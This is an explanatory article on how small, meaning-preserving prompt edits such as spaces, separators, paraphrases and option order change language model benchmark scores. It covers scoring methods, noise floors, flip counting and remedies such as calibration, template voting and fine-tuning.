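# Prompt sensitivity and answer-flipping edits in the evaluation of language models

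## How benchmark answers are produced, scored and compared

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or test scores vary across prompts that ask the same thing. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It writes a reply by adding one piece at a time. Developers and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model's score on MMLU is its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right.

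The tester inserts each question into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout that the whole benchmark shares. The template includes details that a human test-taker would hardly notice, such as whether a space follows a colon. Researchers who study prompt sensitivity deliberately change these details or the wording of the questions. They call such a change a perturbation or an edit, and they call it meaning-preserving if the question's meaning and correct answer stay the same. Most typos and paraphrases qualify. When a meaning-preserving edit changes the model's answer, it casts doubt on the score as a measure of what the model can do, and on the model's reliability for people who type the same question in different ways. How much doubt depends on how testers score the model's output and how much scores vary when the prompt is unchanged.

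### From a question to a mark

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of spaces in multiple-choice prompts, illustrates the process with an MMLU chemistry question about the form in which silicon most commonly occurs in nature. The options are (A) metallic element, (B) sulfide, (C) fluoride and (D) oxide. The template introduces multiple-choice questions about chemistry, gives the question, lists the four options on separate lines and ends with "Answer:".

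A program called a tokenizer then splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, D by itself is token 35 and D with a space in front of it is token 423, so the model receives unrelated numbers for what a reader sees as the same letter.

The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that after "Answer:" the letter D gets a probability of 0.60, A gets 0.08, C 0.05 and B 0.02, with the remaining 0.25 spread over tokens that aren't answer options, such as "The". D is the most probable of the four letters, and the model earns a mark because option D, oxide, is correct.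 Its margin, the gap in probability between the chosen letter and the next most probable one, is 0.52. An edit to the prompt can change the choice only if it shifts the probabilities enough to close that gap.

The example is zero-shot, meaning the model sees only the question. In a few-shot prompt, the tester puts solved questions, commonly five, before the real one so that the model has a pattern to continue. This used to matter a good deal for models not trained to follow instructions. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, considers it unnecessary for current models. Few-shot prompts also require the tester to choose and order the solved questions.

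### Three ways of marking

Multiple choice is popular because free text is hard to mark. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe this difficulty, drawing on their experience maintaining a widely used testing program. The same correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Limiting the answers to a few options at least partly avoids the problem, but testers still have to decide how to determine which option the model chose.

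Log-likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write a reply. The silicon example used this method in its simplest form, with one letter per option. Where the options are longer pieces of text, the tester appends each in turn to the prompt and adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

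log p(first token | prompt) + log p(second token | prompt, first token) + …

Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens penalises long options, because each further token can only lower the sum. For example, a two-token option with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a sum of −1.61, while a one-token option with probability 0.25 has a sum of −1.39, so the shorter option scores higher. Dividing each sum by the option's number of tokens reverses the order, giving −0.80 for the longer option and −1.39 for the shorter one. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, reports scores with this correction for length.

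The method always yields an answer and doesn't require interpreting prose. But it doesn't let the model reason in writing, and it ignores any probability outside the options, such as the 0.25 in the example. It also requires access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their commercial models. *CompMath-MCQ* therefore used log-likelihoods for models with downloadable weights and written replies for the rest.

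Answer extraction uses fixed rules to find the answer in a model's written reply. The simplest rule in Raschka's guide lets the model write up to eight tokens and takes the first A, B, C or D that appears, in upper or lower case. This works when the model replies with a bare letter, but if it replies "The answer is D", the rule returns A, from the first letter of "answer". Testers guard against such errors by asking models to use a set phrase. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told models to conclude with "Final answer: X" and had a program search for that phrase. This kind of extraction can fail if the model doesn't use the phrase, because the program then finds nothing. It can also fail if the model uses the phrase but writes the answer in a form that the comparison doesn't accept, such as "2$" where the answer key has "2.00".

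An AI judge is a second language model that reads the reply and decides whether it matches the correct answer. Some judges instead decide which of two replies is better. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave their judge the question, the reference answer and the candidate's reply, and told it to accept any final answer with the same meaning as the reference. Human markers agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 verdicts that were checked. A judge can handle unexpected wording, but it takes more computation, and its verdicts depend on the model and prompt used. It also still needs some fixed rules, since it has to end with "Final answer: True" or "Final answer: False" so that a program can read the verdict.

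Testers also combine the methods. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a program looks for the letter first, and an AI judge takes over only if the program cannot find one. The choice of method matters for research on prompt sensitivity because an edit may change the form of a reply without changing its substance. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that how sensitive models look depends on the method.

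### Net and gross change

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model, edits the template, and puts them again.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong before the edit | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, and a leaderboard would show this net change of one point. But 11 marks changed, 6 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Each of these changes is a flip, and their total is the gross change.

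The term "flip" comes from research on compression, in which engineers store a model's internal numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that the compressed models' accuracy across seven benchmarks stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original's, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

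Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, although on a four-option question only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 where it was right and 0.43 where it was wrong, so a disturbance of a given size changes wrong answers more easily. One form of compression changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Since about a third or more of the changed wrong answers become correct, the numbers of changes in each direction are roughly equal. The explanation isn't specific to compression, so a prompt edit that slightly disturbs the probabilities should produce the same pattern.

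Their count leaves out changes from one wrong option to another, which don't affect the score. Including them would have raised the figure for MMLU by 43%, so flips understate how often the answer itself changes.

### What varies without an edit

A score also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. A different 500 questions would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so at 80% on 500 questions it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, the accuracy over all the questions the benchmark's makers could have written lies within about 3.5 points of the measured score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

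Replies to the same question also vary. A model usually picks its next token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls the weights. The program divides all logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 1, the more probable one has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

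Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, keeps these two sources apart as data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the choice of replies. The distinction is practical. Asking each question many times and averaging the marks shrinks the prediction noise, but no amount of repetition reduces the data noise. (With one reply per question, the formula for the standard error already covers both.)

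Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, though in principle it should give the same one every time. This happens because computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of addition can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1, because that is the closest number to 1.0016 that the format can represent, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again.

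The order of addition varies because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, and split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, named this as the main cause in a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, explaining that batch size changes with traffic on the server. The same prompt can therefore get a different reply depending on how many other people are using the service. Some software keeps the order the same for every batch size, but it runs more slowly, and customers of commercial services generally can't choose whether it is used.

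Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, make 32,640 next-token predictions with each text processed alone, repeated the run, and then processed the texts in batches of 32. The repeat changed nothing. Batching changed the top token in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. A rate this low hardly matters when the answer is a single letter, but in a long reply one changed token affects everything after it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of written solutions differed somewhere between single and batched processing without the paper's partial remedy.

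Such differences can change a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 combinations. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and to 0.1 points on MATH500.

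### Separating an edit's effect from chance

A study of edits puts the same questions to the same model twice, so a hard set of questions lowers both scores alike and much of the data noise cancels out. This kind of paired comparison can detect much smaller differences. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the tester treats their results as separate samples. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated replies reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

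In a paired comparison, only the flips carry information about the net change. McNemar's test, which *Mind the Gap* applies to its accuracy figures, treats each flip as a coin toss and tests whether one direction occurs more often than chance would explain. The 6-to-5 split in the table is as even as 11 flips can be. If all 11 marks had gone from right to wrong, the split would have been one that chance produces only about once in 1,000 times. The test doesn't measure gross change, so 60 flips in each direction would look like no effect.

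Gross change needs a different baseline, the number of answers that flip between two runs of the unedited prompt. Suppose the model gets each of 30 of the 100 questions right 80% of the time and answers the other 70 the same way every time. Two runs will disagree on each of the 30 with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which gives 9.6 flips on average. The 11 flips after the edit are close to that average. If only 5 questions varied this way, two runs would produce 1.6 flips on average, and 11 would be strong evidence that the edit had an effect.

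A tester who edits only the questions that the model got right in one run, then reports how many it now gets wrong, will find failures even if the edit has no effect. Of the 30 uncertain questions, the model would get 24 right in a typical first run and about 5 of those wrong in the second.

Researchers need to run the unedited prompt several times, with the same settings and on the same service as the edited one, to measure how much the results change without any edit. This amount is called the noise floor. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) estimate it and subtract it from their results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each version of each prompt only once, so they could not do this. They treat their estimate of the prompt's influence as an upper bound wherever replies involve chance.

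Researchers who study small prompt edits start with how far a space or a separator can move a score, and how much of that movement comes from the way answers are marked. They also study what happens inside a model when an answer flips, whether the strongest models still react to typos, paraphrases and meaningless text, and whether a steady average can hide flips in both directions. Other studies concern deliberate searches for useful edits. They examine how much of the gain is luck when a developer tries many prompts and reports the best, whether a search can find an edit that changes the answer to a given question, and whether someone can use the same kind of search to mislead a system that people rely on.

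## Spaces, separators and other formatting changes

Until 2023, most papers on language models did not report how their prompts were laid out, because researchers assumed that layout made little difference to the scores. Some anecdotes suggested that it mattered. In June 2023, for example, the AI researcher Armen Aghajanyan wrote on Twitter that an unreleased model's MMLU score had jumped by 6 to 10 points when he and a colleague labelled the options "(A)" instead of "A". *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that generates many layouts for the same task and estimates the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst of them.

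### Which formats count as equivalent

FormatSpread builds each template from a few kinds of parts. In the template "Passage: … || Answer: …", the dots stand for text that changes from question to question. "Passage" and "Answer" are descriptors, the colon and space after each form a separator, and the two vertical bars join the fields. Multiple-choice templates also have a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper, such as brackets around the letter.

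The program can swap each part for another from a fixed list of commonly used values that Sclar and colleagues compiled. It can change the capitalization of a descriptor, for example from "Passage" to "PASSAGE", but never the word itself. Two templates are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors.

Further rules keep the templates natural enough that a person might plausibly choose them without trying to trip up the model. For example, if no line break comes between two fields, the separators inside them can't contain one either. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the program also changes the instruction to match. The rest of the instruction stays the same, as do the worked examples and their order.

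### Searching on a limited budget

Testing 320 templates on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers for every model and task. FormatSpread needs fewer because it concentrates on the templates most likely to be the best or the worst. It uses Thompson sampling, a method for problems like finding the best of many slot machines when every pull costs money.

The program keeps a probability distribution over each template's true accuracy. If the original template scored 75%, every template starts with a distribution equivalent to 15 right answers out of 20. In each round, the program draws one random accuracy from every template's distribution, picks the template with the highest draw and tests it on 20 new questions. If the model gets 18 of them right, that template's record becomes 33 out of 40, and its estimated accuracy rises to 82.5%. A template with a poor record rarely produces the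 highest draw, so the program soon stops testing it. After using half its budget, the program searches for the worst template instead, keeping the records from the first half.

With 51,200 answers, about a sixth of the number needed for a full evaluation, this search found templates whose spread was within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the templates gave a result within 4 points. Sclar and colleagues rescored the chosen templates on all the questions before comparing the spreads, so lucky results on a few questions didn't inflate them. The search requires only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it cost less than $10 per task on average.

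A simpler search would start from one template and keep any single change that helps. To see whether this could work, Sclar and colleagues checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily across sequences of three templates, each one change away from the last. It did so in 32.4% of the multiple-choice sequences and 33.6% of the others, close to the one third expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Knowing that one change helps therefore doesn't help predict whether the next one will.

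### What the 76 points measure

Sclar and colleagues applied FormatSpread to 53 tasks in which the answer is one of a few options. Their main experiment compared 10 random templates per task on Meta's LLaMA-2 models and on Falcon-7B, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median spread was 7.5 points. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate it.

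The study's best-known figure, a difference of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is the largest gap the researchers report for that model between two equivalent templates. It therefore comes from the model's most sensitive task and the two most extreme templates on it. LLaMA-2-70B had an even larger gap, 87.6 points, in a search over 320 templates. Typical variation is much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for the median task across 500 templates.

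The very large gaps also need careful reading because they can depend on the scoring method. One task asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. A template with a colon after "passage" and "answer" scored 4.3%, and the same template without the colons scored 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels. These scores came from log-likelihoods. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked how the model's written reply began, the template with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%. Later researchers studied directly how much of such spreads comes from the scoring method.

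The spread also depends on how many templates the tester tries, because adding a template can widen it but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 templates to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 templates, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though the two models were scored differently.

Even equally good templates will get somewhat different scores by chance. Suppose 10 templates have the same true accuracy on 1,000 questions, but any two get different marks on 20% of them, in random directions. The best and worst scores would differ by about 3 points on average. The median spread of 7.5 points is well above that, but a spread of 2 or 3 points would be weak evidence that some templates are better than others.

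The ranking of templates on one model only weakly predicts their ranking on another. When one template beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases and on Falcon-7B in 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better template was the same in only 61% of cases.

Formatting changes can reverse which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one template, switching both models to another template reversed the lead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Testing on more questions would not solve this problem, because it would only make the comparison more precise for that one template. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers report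 a range of scores over plausible formats, but saw no need for this when a developer only wants a format that works in a particular product.

All of these models date from 2022 or 2023. The study showed that formatting can matter and how to measure its effect, but its figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

### One character between worked examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Meta and New York University tested a later generation of models on a much smaller change. They changed only the separator between solved questions in a few-shot prompt, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols.

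On MMLU, the spread over the 30 separators ranged from 16 to 29 points across four open models. Gemma-2-9B, for example, scored 60.2% with exclamation marks between the examples and 30.8% with question marks. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the separator. Llama-3.1-70B had a slightly smaller spread than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, but a larger one on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge (40 points versus 29). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four models' spreads ranged from 1.8 to 10.5 points.

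Some of these spreads come from a single character. Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA was 16.4 points, but it scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the 30 separators and 65.0% with the question mark. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, at 45.6 points. It scored 33.0% with question marks, 48.9% with colons, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 separators. Its figure isn't directly comparable with the others because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities, so Su and colleagues had to extract answers from written replies. They also had to replace the original extraction rule, which did not extract the answers correctly.

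In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, the choice of separator can reverse the order of models of similar strength, but it didn't overturn a large difference in ability. This is weaker than their conclusion that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. When the three smaller models all get the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other 5. Llama-3.1-8B comes first only if the models get different separators, such as a line break for Llama (52.0%), a hash sign for Qwen (41.5%) and a question mark for Gemma (30.8%). Llama-3.1-70B beats all three with every separator.

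The line break and the exclamation mark gave the best results overall. The line break may have done well because it is common in training data. It was the most frequent of the separators the researchers counted in a public training dataset. Frequency doesn't obviously explain the exclamation mark's results.

The study also tested a simple remedy, a line at the top of the prompt that names the separator. This raised the average score in every case. Su and colleagues describe it as a gain in robustness, but the spread of scores did not always shrink.

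| Benchmark and model | Average, separator not named | Average, separator named | Spread, separator not named | Spread, separator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
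| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

The extra line nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA, but it helped far more with some separators than with others, so the spread across separators widened by 17 points.

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using ordinary instructions, once in the usual way and once with random separators in place of the line breaks in its chat template. The random separators didn't help. But after the ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with every separator, so there was almost no sensitivity to remove. The paper gives no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning made it robust or it already was.

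The same result casts doubt on the larger model's scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 52.0% with its best separator, less than a model under half its size scored with any separator. Its scores probably understate how many of the questions it could answer. Su and colleagues used a plain test procedure that they did not tune for high scores, and a model that performs poorly with the basic prompt may also be more sensitive to the separator.

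Templates can also contain details that testers don't consider part of the question. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the date in the system prompt, the background text before the user's message. In one example, a task required Granite-3.3-8B to include the word "lacking" in an explanation. With a date in July 2026, the model wrote "lacking in convergence" and passed. With a date in the year 1300, it wrote "lacked stability" and failed, though the sense was much the same. Individual examples like this can't show how often such details change a result.

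### Paraphrased instructions and reordered options

Rewording an instruction changes a prompt more than altering its layout does. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions (recounted in Sadrieh, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). They scored more than 6.5 million prompts, or over 8,000 per model and task on average. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their rankings, and the researchers called for evaluation with many prompts instead of one. Choosing those prompts is difficult because two paraphrases can differ slightly in meaning, which is less of a risk with FormatSpread's changes to spaces and capitals. An average over paraphrases also describes only the kinds of wording that the researchers included.

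Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, even though the options themselves are the same, because models often favour a particular letter or position. Suppose that, without this bias, the correct option's logit would be 0.3 higher than its nearest rival's, and that the bias adds 0.5 to the logit of whichever option is at A. The correct option then leads by 0.8 when it is at A but trails by 0.2 when the rival is there, so the answer flips. If its lead without the bias were more than 0.5, the model would choose it in either case. One correction, PriDe, estimates the bias from a few questions with their options in different orders and removes it from the rest.

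Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, reorder options and also replace some of them with phrases such as "None of these". In one of their examples, a model correctly chose cold atomic gas in an astronomy question. When they moved that option from A to B and put "All of the above" at D in place of a wrong option, the model chose D. The example shows that a model's correct answer can depend on which wrong options are listed with it, but it can't show that the order caused the error, because the order and the wrong options changed together.

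### Combining and correcting answers

Some remedies correct a model's answers afterwards without changing the model. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on 52 tasks, using the same kinds of format changes as FormatSpread. They ran eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on up to 1,000 questions per task. They then compared each remedy's spread over 10 formats with that of a plain prompt containing two worked examples.

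The most successful remedy on the small models was batch calibration, which corrects for a template's tendency to favour one answer whatever the question. Suppose the average log-probability over a batch of questions is −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no". On one question, the model gives "yes" −0.6 and "no" −0.8, so its answer would normally be "yes". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which changes the answer to "no". Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation.

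The correction assumes that the right answers are fairly evenly distributed. If "yes" is the right answer to most questions, the method subtracts a genuine pattern along with the bias. When Seleznyov and colleagues altered the tasks so that 90% of the questions had the same answer, performance fell more with batch calibration than with any other method. The method also requires the model's probabilities and a fixed set of answers, so it can't be used for open-ended replies.

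Template ensembles put each question to the model in several formats and average the resulting probabilities. They reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad template can spoil the average. For example, if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 under four templates but 0.01 under a fifth, the average is 0.48. With only two options, the wrong one averages 0.52, so the ensemble chooses it. A majority vote across the same templates would choose the correct option, four to one.

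Seleznyov and colleagues used such a majority vote for two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Voting requires only the models' answers, so it also works when a company does not reveal their probabilities. On 10 of the tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 points to 1.8 and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with accuracy almost unchanged. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

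The two large models had little sensitivity to begin with, although their spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. With the plain prompt, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had average spreads of 16.1 and 19.0 points on the same tasks. This difference fits a broader pattern that Xie, Liang and colleagues report in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. Across 132,000 prompt variants, they found that higher average performance goes with lower variance. This may be partly because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

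Voting across templates multiplies the computation by the number of templates. It also leaves the model as sensitive to formatting as before, so someone who asks a question only once gets no benefit.

### Training on many templates

A model trained on the same questions in many formats might learn to ignore the format. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. Training on varied formats raised accuracy well above that of the remedies that leave the model unchanged, but it reduced the spread in accuracy across formats on only one of the eight models and increased it on another. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt.

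Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, had more success with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of tasks. Each dataset had several human-written templates that differed in wording and structure as well as layout. The researchers scored written replies from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer's word sequence they contained.

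The simplest method, training on many templates with only one in each batch of training examples, did best in most cases. Compared with training on a single template per dataset, it raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. More elaborate methods add a penalty when the model treats two versions of a question differently. The penalties made the model treat the versions more alike on the training tasks, but the benefit didn't carry over to new tasks.

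Putting every version of a question into the same training batch worked less well. Different templates often produce gradients that would adjust the same parameter in opposite directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik found this conflict in 57% to 64% of the parameters they examined.

Sadrieh tries to resolve these conflicts in his master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Suppose three templates produce adjustments of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 to a parameter. Ordinary training would use their average, 0.13. Sadrieh's method first discards the smallest fifth of each template's adjustments. Then, for each parameter, it finds whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total and averages only those. In this example it averages the positive ones, which gives 0.4. A variant discards adjustments at random instead of by size.

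To judge the results, Sadrieh distinguishes between the spread of whole scores and the variation on individual questions. Suppose a model gets question 1 right only with template X and question 2 right only with template Y. Both templates score 50%, so the spread is zero, even though every answer depends on the template. This is the difference between net and gross change again. Formally, he compares the spread of the average scores with the average of each question's own spread:

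interaction fraction = 1 − (spread of the average scores ÷ average spread per question)

In the example, the fraction is 1 − 0/1 = 1. If one template were best and another worst on every question, it would be 0. The fraction averaged 54% across the trained models and test datasets, so comparing the best and worst templates missed more than half of the sensitivity on individual questions. The fraction ranged from 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question, to more than 70% on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

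On the two smallest models, Sadrieh's method roughly halved the variance between templates on individual questions, counting only questions the model could answer with at least one template. Accuracy fell somewhat for Llama 3.2 1B, while Qwen3 0.6B became more accurate and more consistent. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained with LoRA, the method lost its advantage. He suggests that LoRA adjustments can't be combined parameter by parameter, but he did not test a version of the method designed for LoRA.

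A model can also become consistent without becoming correct. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the answers of an ordinarily trained Llama 3.2 1B had varied most. With his method, the model answered four of them the same way with every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The gap between the best and worst templates also remained large. Averaged over the training methods in the thesis, it ranged from 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B to 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. These figures come from written replies. The gap shrank for all four models when Sadrieh had them rank the possible answers by probability instead.

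## How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring method

On Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task, one template scored higher by log-likelihood and the other by written replies, so some of the apparent sensitivity may have come from the scoring method. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from such measurement effects rather than from a weakness of the models. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and compared scores from conventional methods with scores from an AI judge.

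### How a correct answer loses its mark

Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice and used the same 12 templates, which GPT-4o had written as paraphrases. Four templates number the options instead of lettering them, and five specify a set phrase for the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The conventional scoring method for these benchmarks was log-likelihood, which does not use the model's written reply.

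Suppose a tester puts the chemistry question about silicon, whose correct option is D, into the template with that phrase. The model is about to write "I have chosen option D", so its most probable first token is "I", with a probability of perhaps 0.97. The four letters share the rest, say 0.012 for A and 0.008 for D. A tester who compares only the letters records A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have gone on to write D. With a template that ends in "Final answer:", the model would probably start with the letter itself, and the same method would record D and mark it right.

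Such mismatches used to be common. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option the model chose in its written answer. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. This model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. The mismatch was 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and between 9% and 15% for three models from Mistral.

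The same researchers found that one template detail distorted the probabilities far more than the written answers. On survey questions, they showed the larger Llama 2 model an example of the reply format that happened to end in "Answer: C". The first-token method then selected C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they just told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

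When testers score written replies, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The smaller Llama 2 model refused to answer any of MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, so its written replies got no marks on that subject, while first-token scoring still gave it some. Which score is right depends on whether the tester wants to know what the model can do or what a user would get.

Fixed rules for scoring free text can fail too. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories and film scripts, Hua and colleagues' conventional method counted the words the reply shared with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years", the reply "Fifty years" gets half a mark because one of its two words matches. The reply "It took fifty years" gets a third of a mark because one of its four words matches. The templates for this benchmark imitate styles as different as a quiz show and a court deposition, which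 may well affect how the model phrases its answer.

These failures distort a comparison most when they affect one prompt more than another. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a strict prompt that required replies to begin with "Answer:" and a permissive one that set no format. The main extraction rule worked on every reply to the strict prompt but often failed on the prose that the permissive prompt produced. A backup rule extracted answers from 76 more replies, all under the permissive prompt, and raised that prompt's score by 0.085. Because the difference between the prompts depended so much on the extraction rule, the paper does not estimate it.

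### The same templates with an AI judge

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). All seven generated replies with greedy decoding. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, with instructions to decide whether the reply matched the reference and not to answer the question itself.

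The largest change was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90.3% and the standard deviation fell to half a point. The templates that seemed to reduce Gemma to guessing hardly affected how many of its written answers were correct.

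Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates put the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for four models is

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 10

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. If two neighbouring models swap places, each has d = 1, and the correlation is 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check by human markers.

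| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, AI judge, same models | Rank correlation, AI judge, all seven models | Questions with the same mark in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested | 66% |
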